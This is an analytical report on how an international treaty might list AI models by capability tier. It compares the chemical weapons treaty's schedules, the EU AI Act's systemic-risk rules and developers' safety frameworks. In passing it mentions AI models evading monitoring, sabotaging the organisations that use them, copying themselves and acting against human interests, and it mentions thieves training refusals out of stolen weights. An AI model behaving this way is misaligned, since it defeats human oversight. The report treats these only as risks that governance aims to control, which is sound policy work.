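# Listing AI models by capability tier in an international treaty

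## What a treaty schedule does, and what it would mean to list AI models

The Chemical Weapons Convention is an international treaty, in force since 1997, under which member states may not develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons and must destroy any they have. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) counts 193 members. An annex to the treaty lists chemicals in three schedules. A state whose factories handle a listed chemical must declare them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, which sends inspectors if the factories handle more than a certain quantity. That quantity depends on which schedule the chemical is on.

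A capability schedule for AI would likewise sort trained models into tiers by what they can do, and attach duties of declaration and inspection to each tier. No treaty does this as of October 2026, and nobody has settled what such a list should contain. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, includes among its open questions which capabilities countries should agree are too dangerous to spread.

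### How the chemical schedules work

OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* sets guidelines for assigning a chemical to a schedule, based on how toxic it is, how close it is to a finished weapon if it is a precursor (an ingredient for making a toxic chemical), and how much ordinary use it has. Schedule 1 covers chemicals that have a history as weapons, or a high potential for that use, and little or no other use. A chemical can also qualify if its structure closely resembles that of one already on the schedule, or if a single final production step turns it into one. Schedule 2 covers toxic chemicals and important precursors that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers those that industry may make in bulk, including some that states have used as weapons.

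The wording of the guidelines loosens from one schedule to the next. A Schedule 1 chemical poses a "high risk" and has properties that "would" enable its use as a weapon. For Schedule 2, the risk is "significant" and the properties "could" enable that use; for Schedule 3, there is "a risk" and they "might". The guidelines set no figure for toxicity. The UK government (2016) tells British companies that the schedules are "roughly based on the degree of commercial use and relevance to chemical warfare". Negotiators weigh the criteria and argue over them before they list a chemical, and after that a plant manager only has to look it up on the list.

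One entry can cover a whole family of chemicals, since every combination of certain side groups on a molecule counts as listed unless the annex exempts it. The lists are therefore long. The 2024 edition of the handbook of scheduled chemicals includes 2,236 chemicals that members declared between 1997 and the end of 2023, according to the *Handbook on Chemicals* page of NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty.

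The duties are in a second annex, on verification. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives three declaration thresholds for Schedule 2: 1 kg for a chemical with an asterisk in part A of the schedule, 100 kg for any other chemical in part A, and 1 tonne for a chemical in part B. A member must declare any plant site that produced, processed or consumed more than the threshold in any of the previous three years, or is expected to in the next year. Inspection starts at ten times each threshold. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) guidance for industry gives the same quantities and ratio. Schedule 3 counts production only, and the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site gives thresholds of 30 tonnes for declaration and 200 tonnes for inspection.

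Countries must also declare some factories that make no scheduled chemicals. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, in the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the treaty text, sets production thresholds for ordinary organic chemicals, with a lower threshold for those that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. The UK government says such plants matter because they are versatile.

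| Class of chemical | Declaration | Inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Every approved facility; laboratories that make under 100 g a year for research or medicine are exempt | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2, part A, with asterisk | Over 1 kg a year | Over 10 kg a year |
| Schedule 2, part A, all others | Over 100 kg | Over 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B | Over 1 tonne | Over 10 tonnes |
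| Schedule 3 | Over 30 tonnes | Over 200 tonnes |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Over 30 tonnes of one chemical at one plant | Over 200 tonnes |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals in total | Over 200 tonnes at one site | Any declared site |

Inspections also get lighter down the list. A Schedule 2 inspection may last up to 96 hours and requires 48 hours' notice. A Schedule 3 inspection may last up to 24 hours and requires 120 hours' notice, and the OPCW chooses the sites by weighted random selection. Trade rules loosen too. Members may trade Schedule 2 chemicals only with one another, but they may sell Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members that sign an end-use certificate.

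Even under Schedule 1, a member may hold up to 1 tonne of these chemicals in all for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. Most of the production must take place at a single small facility with no reaction vessel larger than 100 litres, which OPCW monitors through inspections and on-site instruments. A member must declare a new facility 180 days before it opens. Notice requirements are relaxed for medical shipments of 5 milligrams or less of saxitoxin, a Schedule 1 toxin.

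### The ban reaches further than the lists

The schedules guide where inspectors look. The annex that contains them says they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Article II of the treaty, as published by the OPCW, defines any toxic chemical or precursor as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, agriculture, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

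This rule is the general purpose criterion, and tear gas illustrates it. By the treaty's definition, riot control agents such as tear gas are on no schedule. Police may use tear gas in their own country, but OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that an army that uses it as a method of warfare is using a chemical weapon.

A treaty can list a model on a capability schedule without banning it. Listing could oblige a government to declare the model and admit inspectors, while a separate article prohibited certain uses of any model, listed or not. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, finds that many go further and make permission to continue training a model or release it depend on test results. A list of that kind works as a licensing system, and governments would fight much harder over each entry.

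*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) proposes a new definition of a weapon, under which an AI system is weaponized if somebody intentionally uses it to do harm, or if it has the "objective immediate capability" to do harm, whatever its developer intended. A system able to design new pathogens would count as weaponized because of that ability alone. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no equivalent of the capability test, since toxicity alone never makes a chemical a weapon under that treaty.

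There is still a reason to want something like it. A ban by purpose works when someone intends the harm. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) also worry about a powerful AI system acting on its own against human interests. Nobody would have intended that harm, so the general purpose criterion would not cover it.

### What a model is, and how testers find out what it can do

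A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which a program uses to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. To train the model, a computer runs the program on enormous amounts of text or other data and gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs improve by some chosen measure. Developers do not program each ability individually, and they learn much of what the model can do only after training.

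Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. (FLOPS, with a capital S, measures speed in operations per second.) Wasil, Reed and colleagues put the most powerful models of 2024 at about 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, cite an estimate that the compute used to train top models grew 1.5 billion times in fourteen years. More compute has tended to produce more capable models, and researchers have found that performance improves fairly predictably as models, data and compute grow together. But a capability schedule would list models by what they can do, not by the compute used to train them.

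Testers measure what a model can do with evaluations, which are tests run under a stated procedure. The abilities that worry treaty writers include cyberattack, deception, help with acquiring weapons, and self-proliferation, meaning that a model spreads copies of itself. A tester might ask the model about laboratory work in virology, or give it a computer network to break into. The result depends heavily on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, budget and further training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. A model that fails a task when given one plain instruction may succeed when it can run code, search for documents and try fifty times.

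For this reason, it is much easier for an evaluation to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, while one which passes is not necessarily dangerous, since answering questions about biology falls far short of helping a novice build a weapon. The two points are compatible, though they seem to conflict, because a failure is reassuring only if the testers tried hard enough, and a pass on an easy test is weak evidence that a model could cause real harm. A treaty that set tiers by test score would have both problems.

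### Where a model differs from a chemical

A laboratory can identify a chemical. Schedule 2 declarations carry a structural formula and a registry number, and inspectors take samples at a plant to check for scheduled chemicals that nobody declared. Once the laboratory has identified a molecule, inspectors can look up its dangerous properties, because chemists worked them out long ago. Inspectors could also identify an AI model, by comparing two files and establishing that they hold identical weights, but they have to infer what each new model can do from its behaviour. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, describe the shift as one from "is this substance present?" to "is this capability dangerous?"

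They also argue that civilian use makes AI structurally harder to handle, because sarin has no civilian use while a computing cluster can train both medical models and cyberweapons. That somewhat overstates the contrast. Sarin is the extreme case, and the treaty already regulates dangerous chemicals that industry makes in bulk, with reporting bands for Schedule 3 that run to more than 100,000 tonnes a year of a single chemical. But the treaty has never needed a fresh judgement about danger each time a new item appears, because negotiators made that judgement for chemicals when they wrote the list.

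AI models also have no equivalent of a chemical's quantity. Almost every duty in the table above applies only from a certain amount, and quantity also serves as evidence of intent, because a stock too large for its stated purpose is suspect under Article II. Inspectors can compare a chemical plant's records with its declaration to see whether material has disappeared. But anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them and leave the original in place, and each copy is as capable as the original. The rule that limits trade in Schedule 2 chemicals to members would have very little effect on a model whose developer had put the weights on the internet. A treaty could instead count running copies or the computing power that serves them, but these measure the scale of use, and an attacker may need only one stolen copy.

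Finally, a chemical's properties are fixed, whereas a model's abilities can grow after testing if somebody trains it further or connects the same weights to better software and tools. A tier would therefore apply to a model under particular conditions, and the treaty would have to specify those conditions and the changes that require a new test. The field as a whole is also changing. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical treaty's 1997 protocols largely still hold, whereas AI capabilities evolve in cycles of 6 to 24 months.

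### For and against listing by capability

A capability schedule is attractive because it targets the danger itself. The usual alternative is a threshold in training compute, but Gupta and Reddie argue that such thresholds miss harmful systems that took little compute and cover large ones that have no path to a weapon. Their example of harmful low-compute systems is the Ukrainian military's use of models with only millions of parameters (the individual numbers among the weights) on modest hardware. In January 2025 the US Department of Commerce issued a framework that controlled exports of chips and model weights largely by computing power, and within four months the department announced that it would rescind the framework. The debate had been about burdens on industry and diplomacy because, Gupta and Reddie argue, nobody had defined the harm the framework was meant to prevent. A list of capabilities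 would at least force governments to define that harm.

The Ukrainian example also shows a weakness of listing models by capability, however. A model small enough for a battlefield device is very hard for an inspector to find, whether or not its capability is listed.

Al Ramiah and colleagues argue against using evaluations as the main trigger because tests look for dangers that somebody has thought of, and an advanced system may fail in ways that nobody has anticipated. They add that a compute threshold takes effect before training, when there is still time to stop. The chemical treaty's drafters also faced the problem of unknown dangers, since a new poison may be on no list. They responded with the general purpose criterion and required declarations from factories that make unscheduled chemicals. A capability schedule could partly address the problem with similar backstops, such as a duty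 to declare any very large training run, whatever the model turns out to do.

Measurement is the more practical obstacle. Every member's laboratories can weigh a substance in the same units, but there is no agreed unit for a model's ability to help with a biological weapon, and no standard test that governments have accepted as binding. Compute looks much better in this respect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons for preferring it: training runs need visible infrastructure, governments can restrict access to chips, and operations can be counted. But it also finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. The advantage of compute therefore depends partly on future verification. Al Ramiah and colleagues would still use evaluations to show when the compute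 limit needs lowering because developers have learned to reach the same performance with less compute.

### What a drafter has to decide

The decisions depend on one another, and this is roughly the order in which they come up.

1. What to list: one measure of overall ability, or separate entries for hazards such as biological weapons and cyberattack.
2. Where each tier begins, and whether to borrow the line from existing law or from the thresholds that AI developers have set for themselves.
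3. Which tests count, with what tools, budget and effort at elicitation, so that two laboratories would reach the same answer.
4. Which tier a model gets when the results fall on both sides of a line.
5. When the duty to declare begins. Chemical plants declare next year's planned Schedule 2 and 3 activities 60 days before the year starts, and they know what they are going to make. A developer about to train a model can only forecast what it will be able to do.
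6. Whose finding settles the tier: the developer's, a government's or an international body's.
7. How the tiers fit with lists based on computing power, and what happens to a model that reaches a listed capability with very little of it.
8. Who may change the list, and how quickly.
9. Who gets to see it. OPCW's secretariat passes the lists of declared plant sites to member states on request. A list of the most capable models would also be a guide to which weights are worth stealing.

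## How EU law classifies models as posing systemic risk

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, contains the nearest thing to a capability tier in existing law. It puts some general-purpose AI models in a single stricter class, models "with systemic risk", because of their capabilities or impact. Their developers, whom the Act calls providers, must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office.

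Only general-purpose models can be classified as posing systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only plays chess or forecasts the weather does not qualify, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP. A specialised protein-design model would presumably not qualify either, which would matter for a treaty concerned with biological weapons.

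### Two routes into the class

Under Article 51(1)(a) of the AI Act, a model is classified as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks (standard sets of scored tasks). Under Article 51(1)(b), the European Commission can also classify a model this way by deciding that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. The Commission's *Article 51* page gives this text as it stood on 27 July 2026, after the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) had amended other parts of the Act.

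The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Article 51(2) presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has these capabilities. The European Commission has estimated that a training run of this size costs tens of millions of euros. According to Recital 111, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by the compliance company Holistic AI, the FLOP count is cumulative and includes the main training run, the generation of synthetic data and any fine-tuning before release.

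The recital describes 10^25 as an initial threshold, which the Commission should adjust over time and supplement with benchmarks. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to do this when necessary through delegated acts, which change specified parts of a law without the full legislative procedure. The threshold was still 10^25 in July 2026.

The European Commission applies the Act more narrowly than it is worded. Under Article 51, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP that matches the best in the world counts as posing systemic risk, and Article 52 requires its provider to notify the Commission. But under the Commission's guidelines, only compute triggers the duty to notify until a delegated act adds other tests, apart from a rule on modified models. In its answers to developers' questions, the Commission also says it does not expect providers of models below 10^25 FLOP to notify it or meet the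 safety duties unless it has designated their model. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently. For now, capability matters only when a provider argues that its model should not be classified as posing systemic risk or when the Commission seeks to designate a model.

### Notice and rebuttal

A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the condition, or once it becomes known that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. Because developers allocate computing power long in advance, the guidelines tell them to estimate the total before the main training run starts. A company that plans to use 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks of making that estimate, even though the model may not exist yet, and must explain how it reached the figure. A company that plans to use 8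 × 10^24 FLOP has nothing to report yet, but it must keep counting, because later training of the same model adds to the total.

The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model, whatever the releases are called, because it has found no good way to decide which changes make a model new. The duty to assess risks continues for as long as the model is in development or use. A treaty could define its entries in the same way, so that a listing would cover a whole line of releases and a developer could not escape it by renaming one.

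When a provider notifies the Commission, it may argue that its model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk, most obviously because the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The provider bears the burden of proof. In its guidelines, the Commission asks for benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished, and strongly advises providers to describe the architecture, the training data and the tools the model is expected to use. The Commission weighs this evidence against the training compute, including how far it exceeds the threshold, and decides whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. A provider at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP should therefore have an easier case than one at 10^26.

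Safeguards are not grounds for excluding a model. In the Commission's view, a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks, which its provider must keep assessing and reducing. Training a model to refuse questions about nerve agents, for example, does not exempt it. This rule is sensible for any list based on capability, because someone who steals the weights can try to train the refusals away.

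The duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition, even while the Commission considers the provider's arguments against classification. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision, so a delay disadvantages only the provider. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission may then reverse its decision.

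### Designation and the Annex XIII criteria

The Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel may send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions of Article 51. The alert must give the facts and reasons behind it. An alert does not classify a model by itself, but the Commission may then use its investigative powers. If a provider fails to make a required notification, the Commission can still designate the model and can fine the provider.

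For a model that is not already in the class, the Commission works from a list of criteria, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Annex XIII*:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- training compute, or substitutes for it such as cost, time or energy;
- the kinds of input and output, for example text, images or biological sequences;
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use;
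- reach in the EU market, where the Commission presumes a high impact once the model is available to 10,000 registered business users;
- the number of registered end-users.

Only the entry on benchmarks and evaluations deals directly with what a model can do. The annex sets no weights or minimum scores, and recital 111 calls for an overall assessment. The European Commission says autonomy or tool use can be decisive. This flexibility helps the regulator deal with an unusual model, but two careful assessors could apply the same criteria to the same model and disagree.

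A provider must wait six months after a designation before asking the Commission to reassess it, and must give objective and detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of all models classified as posing systemic risk and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets.

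The CADE Project's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* summarises a 2025 study of how the criterion of reach might work. Paul Röttger and Dirk Hovy led the study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. The study defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, and argues that a model well behind the best can still do harm if millions of people get biased or misleading answers from it every day. Under the proposal, providers would report user numbers monthly, and the AI Office would add them up to decide when a model's reach justified classifying it as posing systemic risk. Providers with only a few thousand users would be exempt. The study acknowledges that this could bring more providers under the rules and that regulators would need new expertise in social effects.

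Reach is EU law's closest equivalent to the chemical treaty's tonnage thresholds, since it measures how widely a model is used. It suits harms that build up over millions of conversations. It is of very little use for judging weapons risks, because a stolen copy has no registered users. A treaty that used reach would do better to attach separate duties to it than to include it in an assessment of capability.

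### A line that moves with the frontier

Because the Act compares each model with the most advanced ones, the capability needed for classification rises as the field improves. The guidelines state that the Commission does not take high-impact capabilities to mean "a fixed level of capabilities". A fixed danger threshold would instead cover every model with a given ability, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, however many better models exist. The chemical schedules are closer to this, since sarin stays in Schedule 1 even if someone invents a more toxic agent.

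A dangerous model could fall outside the systemic-risk class altogether if it is behind the frontier and not widely used. Suppose a model that could give a novice dangerous help was among the most advanced when its provider notified the Commission. Three years later, when the best models are far ahead, another company trains a model with the same abilities, using 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The second company can argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, and under the definition it would be right. Designation might not bring the model into the class either, because it also requires capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the leading models.

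There are reasons to accept a relative line. The European Commission gives one when it says that the class may change with "potential societal adaptation to increasingly advanced models". If software companies use new models to find and fix weaknesses in their own software, the ability to exploit those weaknesses becomes less dangerous. This argument is fairly good for cyberattacks but much weaker for biology, where vaccines and surveillance take years to build. With a relative line, lawmakers also don't have to agree on exactly which abilities are dangerous, and attention stays on the models most likely to have abilities that nobody has tested for. A fixed line would cover more models every year, including cheap ones, until governments had to inspect a very large number of developers or relax the duties.

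In practice the contrast is smaller, because the Act's presumption is itself a fixed threshold. If the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP while developers use more compute, models that are no longer near the frontier will keep exceeding it. The Commission will then have to raise the figure, handle many rebuttals or leave the duties in place for models that the definition was not meant to cover.

A relative threshold would cause further problems in a treaty. Because models are judged against capabilities "recorded" in the most advanced models, a government that kept its best model secret would leave other countries using the wrong benchmark. The duties would also fall almost entirely on the few countries with the most advanced models, whose consent the treaty most needs. Countries some way behind could train models as capable as the previous year's best without taking on any duties.

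### The record so far

The Commission has been slow to develop the capability side of the system. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026), a report for the news service MLex, describes an unpublished internal document that listed the criteria for designating models among the implementing rules the Commission had "de-prioritized" for the year. This is a single outlet's account. The document concerns further rules, so the Commission could still designate a model under the current Annex XIII.

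However, the Commission would have had difficulty gathering the evidence. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that by May 2026 the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model without getting access to it. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested the model. OpenAI had voluntarily offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber.

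The expert panel is also new. The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement* reported the appointment of its 60 members, whose remit includes how to classify models. The newspaper's *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reported that the panel had held its first meeting by the end of July.

Enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, the AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require providers to reduce risks, and in serious cases have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. Because the Commission counts all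 releases from one pre-training run as the same model, the later deadline may also apply to some products launched in 2026.

The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and to use formal powers when these fail, according to the CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* and on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Mondaq article describes two sets of requests, one on safety and security and one on copyright and training data. The copyright set went to more than 30 companies. The Commission did not name the recipients of the safety questions,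 though one of its vice-presidents reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Mätzler adds that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties.

There is no public record of the Commission designating any model by early October 2026, on capability alone or on any other ground. It also does not appear to have published the list that Article 52 requires, and without that list an unannounced designation would be hard to detect. The AI Office evidently has a working idea of which providers are in the class, since it sent them extra questions. They most likely entered through the compute presumption. If so, the EU has yet to show that a regulator can place a model in a legal class by assessing its capabilities.

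### What a treaty could borrow

The presumption would be the easiest part of the EU's approach to transfer to a treaty. It gives governments a duty to declare that takes effect before training, without requiring them to agree on a test first. Rebuttal makes a crude compute figure more tolerable, because a developer whose large model turns out to be weak can contest the classification. The EU also puts the burden of proof on the party that has the information and keeps the duties in force during the dispute. In a treaty, though, a government would probably have to make the case for its developer, and the evidence the Commission asks for, such as architecture and training methods, is what companies and armies most want to keep secret.

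Designation would let a treaty cover capable models that took too little compute to trigger the presumption, but it is much harder to transfer to a treaty than the presumption is. The Commission can designate a model over its provider's objection and has sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Treaty members would have to give an international body similar authority over models developed in their own countries or vote on each case, and a country with a leading model would have to accept that it might be overruled.

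The Commission's power also rests on the EU market. Foreign companies comply because they want to sell there, and the Commission can fine them or have their models withdrawn. Even this power has limits. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Meta has not signed the voluntary code of practice, which gives companies a way to show compliance. When the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the bloc would pay "a very big price". A treaty body would have no market of its own. Its members could agree to keep unlisted or undeclared models out of their markets, as the chemical treaty restricts trade in Schedule 2 chemicals to members, but each government would have to enforce that against its own companies and allies.

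The Act also applies only to models placed on the EU market. The European Commission counts internal use as placing on the market at least when it is essential to a product or service for others, or when it affects people's rights in the EU. The Act excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research. A model that a government trains for its own armed forces and never supplies to anyone would not count as placed on the market. To cover such a model, a treaty would have to attach its duties to training or possessing a model instead.

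## Turning developers' capability levels into a common scale

The largest AI developers already sort their own models by dangerous ability. Most of their levels describe a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, whereas the EU's systemic-risk class changes as the most advanced models improve. A treaty could borrow the developers' definitions. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes something similar for deciding who may use which models. Outside bodies would assign the tiers and could reuse the developers' thresholds and evaluations. However, each company wrote its levels for its own models, so the same model could meet one company's threshold but not another's.

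The levels are based on what a 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay release or further development until they are. People who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it comes. A treaty schedule would pair tiers with duties in the same way.

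The primer also recommends a buffer, so that the duties start when tests suggest a model is close to the capability. A company may therefore treat a model as having reached a level only because it could not show that the model had not. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra.

### The levels now in force

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help for people with a basic technical background, and CB-2 concerns new weapons that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. The third threshold covers automated research, and the fourth covers AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them.

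OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last rewritten in April 2025, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. At the High level, a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and at the Critical level it could open new ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and EU rules, has three tiers for each of several hazards. Tier 1 covers help that adds little to what public sources already provide. Tiers 2 and 3 correspond closely to High and Critical.

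Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses critical capability levels. The company identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and sets each level at the minimum abilities a model would need to do so. It has separate sets of levels for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intentions. In April 2026 the company added tracked capability levels in some areas. These start an assessment once a risk becomes significant but before the model reaches a critical level, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's analysis of the update.

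Meta and xAI have also published frameworks, which the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) dates to July and August 2025. The institute compares eight developers and names no framework for the three Chinese ones, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counts twelve companies with published policies by December 2025, none of them Chinese. A scale built from these policies would be mostly American, and China could reasonably object to treaty tiers written by its companies' competitors.

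Developers' capability levels cover cyberattacks less thoroughly than weapons. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, although Anthropic assesses cyber risk in tiers in a separate compliance framework, written for California's SB 53, a law in force since January 2026. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, includes a tier for models that can carry out damaging attacks on their own at no greater cost than hiring human experts.

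Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all leave safeguards out when they decide whether a model has reached a capability level. Google DeepMind defines its levels "absent mitigation measures". Under its first framework, OpenAI decided whether to release a model based on its score after mitigation, according to the Carnegie Endowment. It now considers safeguards at a later step, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The European Commission also disregards safeguards when it classifies a model, so leaving them out may be the easiest part of a common definition to agree on.

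The table compares the published levels for the three hazards. Because none of them counts safeguards, it has no column for them.

| Hazard and level | User assumed | Baseline | Ability or harm | What crossing triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons: Anthropic CB-1 | People with, for example, a science degree | None stated | Making or obtaining, and deploying, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Filters on requests and answers, vetted access, protection of the weights |
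| Weapons: Anthropic CB-2 | A well-funded team that includes recent PhDs | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | Designing and deploying a new weapon with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse | The same protections over more kinds of use; policy advice on specific threats |
| Weapons: OpenAI tier 2 (High) | Anyone with basic relevant training | Tools available in 2021 | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | Security controls; safeguards against misuse on release |
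| Weapons: OpenAI tier 3 (Critical) | An expert, or nobody | None stated | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or producing a regulated or new biological agent without human help | Unspecified in the 2025 framework |
| Cyber: OpenAI tier 2 (High) | Small organisations | None stated | Automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | As for weapons, and probably safeguards on large-scale internal use |
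| Cyber: OpenAI tier 3 (Critical) | Nobody, or someone who only sets a broad goal | None stated | Attacking unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or planning and executing new kinds of attack | Unspecified in the 2025 framework |
| Cyber: METR's example | Nobody | Cost of human experts | Solving, half the time, tasks that take a median expert eight hours | Stronger security for the weights; identity checks on users |
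| AI research: Anthropic | The developer | Its own research staff, or the fastest sustained progress without much AI help | Replacing all research staff, or doubling the pace of progress | Security research, detailed logs, outside review |
| AI research: OpenAI (High) | OpenAI's researchers | Those researchers' own output | An impact like giving each of them a skilled assistant | Security controls |

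The OpenAI triggers come from *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version. The commentary found that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses at the Critical level. If a treaty copied OpenAI's levels, its drafters would therefore have to write the duties for the most dangerous models themselves.

Drafters could also misread Anthropic's term "AI Safety Level", or ASL, which appears in phrases such as "ASL-3 protections". Since October 2024, Anthropic has used the term for a set of safeguards and no longer for a model, so a treaty that listed "ASL-3 models" would list them by how well their developer protects them.

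The thresholds for automated research are the hardest to transfer. Anthropic's threshold is met either if models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers use 3 times as much compute in a normal year and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, so the pace has doubled when a single year brings about 81. Doubling each researcher's output would not necessarily double the pace of progress.

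Both conditions describe a company's research programme more than a model. The same weights might replace the staff of a small laboratory but not the staff of a large one. To check the second condition, an inspector would need years of internal data on progress and would have to judge what caused it. OpenAI's High level has the same problem because it depends on the model's effect on OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI's compliance tiers for loss of control come closer to describing the model. A tier 2 model matches an expert on complex, sustained tasks and can also reliably evade monitoring. A very able model that could not hide what it was doing would fall outside that tier.

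### Biological and chemical weapons in detail

Anthropic and OpenAI describe novices in nearly the same way. Anthropic's novice has a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, and OpenAI's has "a basic relevant technical background". The Carnegie Endowment's primer gives a third, illustrative description, written without a company's commercial or legal concerns. Its novices are determined, reasonably talented people with moderate time and money but no deep expertise.

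The definitions require different levels of harm. CB-1 requires a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and Anthropic reserves "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as the destabilisation of global systems. OpenAI's tier 2 requires only a known biological or chemical threat. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI's examples of severe harm start at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A model that could help a novice poison a few hundred people would meet OpenAI's definition but probably not Anthropic's.

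Anthropic and OpenAI also disagree about how far the novice has to get. Under Anthropic's CB-1, the model must help someone make or obtain a weapon and deploy it, while OpenAI's tier requires only help creating one. Anthropic's definition used to be closer to OpenAI's. In May 2025, its equivalent threshold was significant help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The current text replaces that "or" with an "and", drops radiological and nuclear weapons, and adds the condition about catastrophic damage. Each change narrows the definition, although Anthropic says a model at CB-1 will keep protections at least as strong as before.

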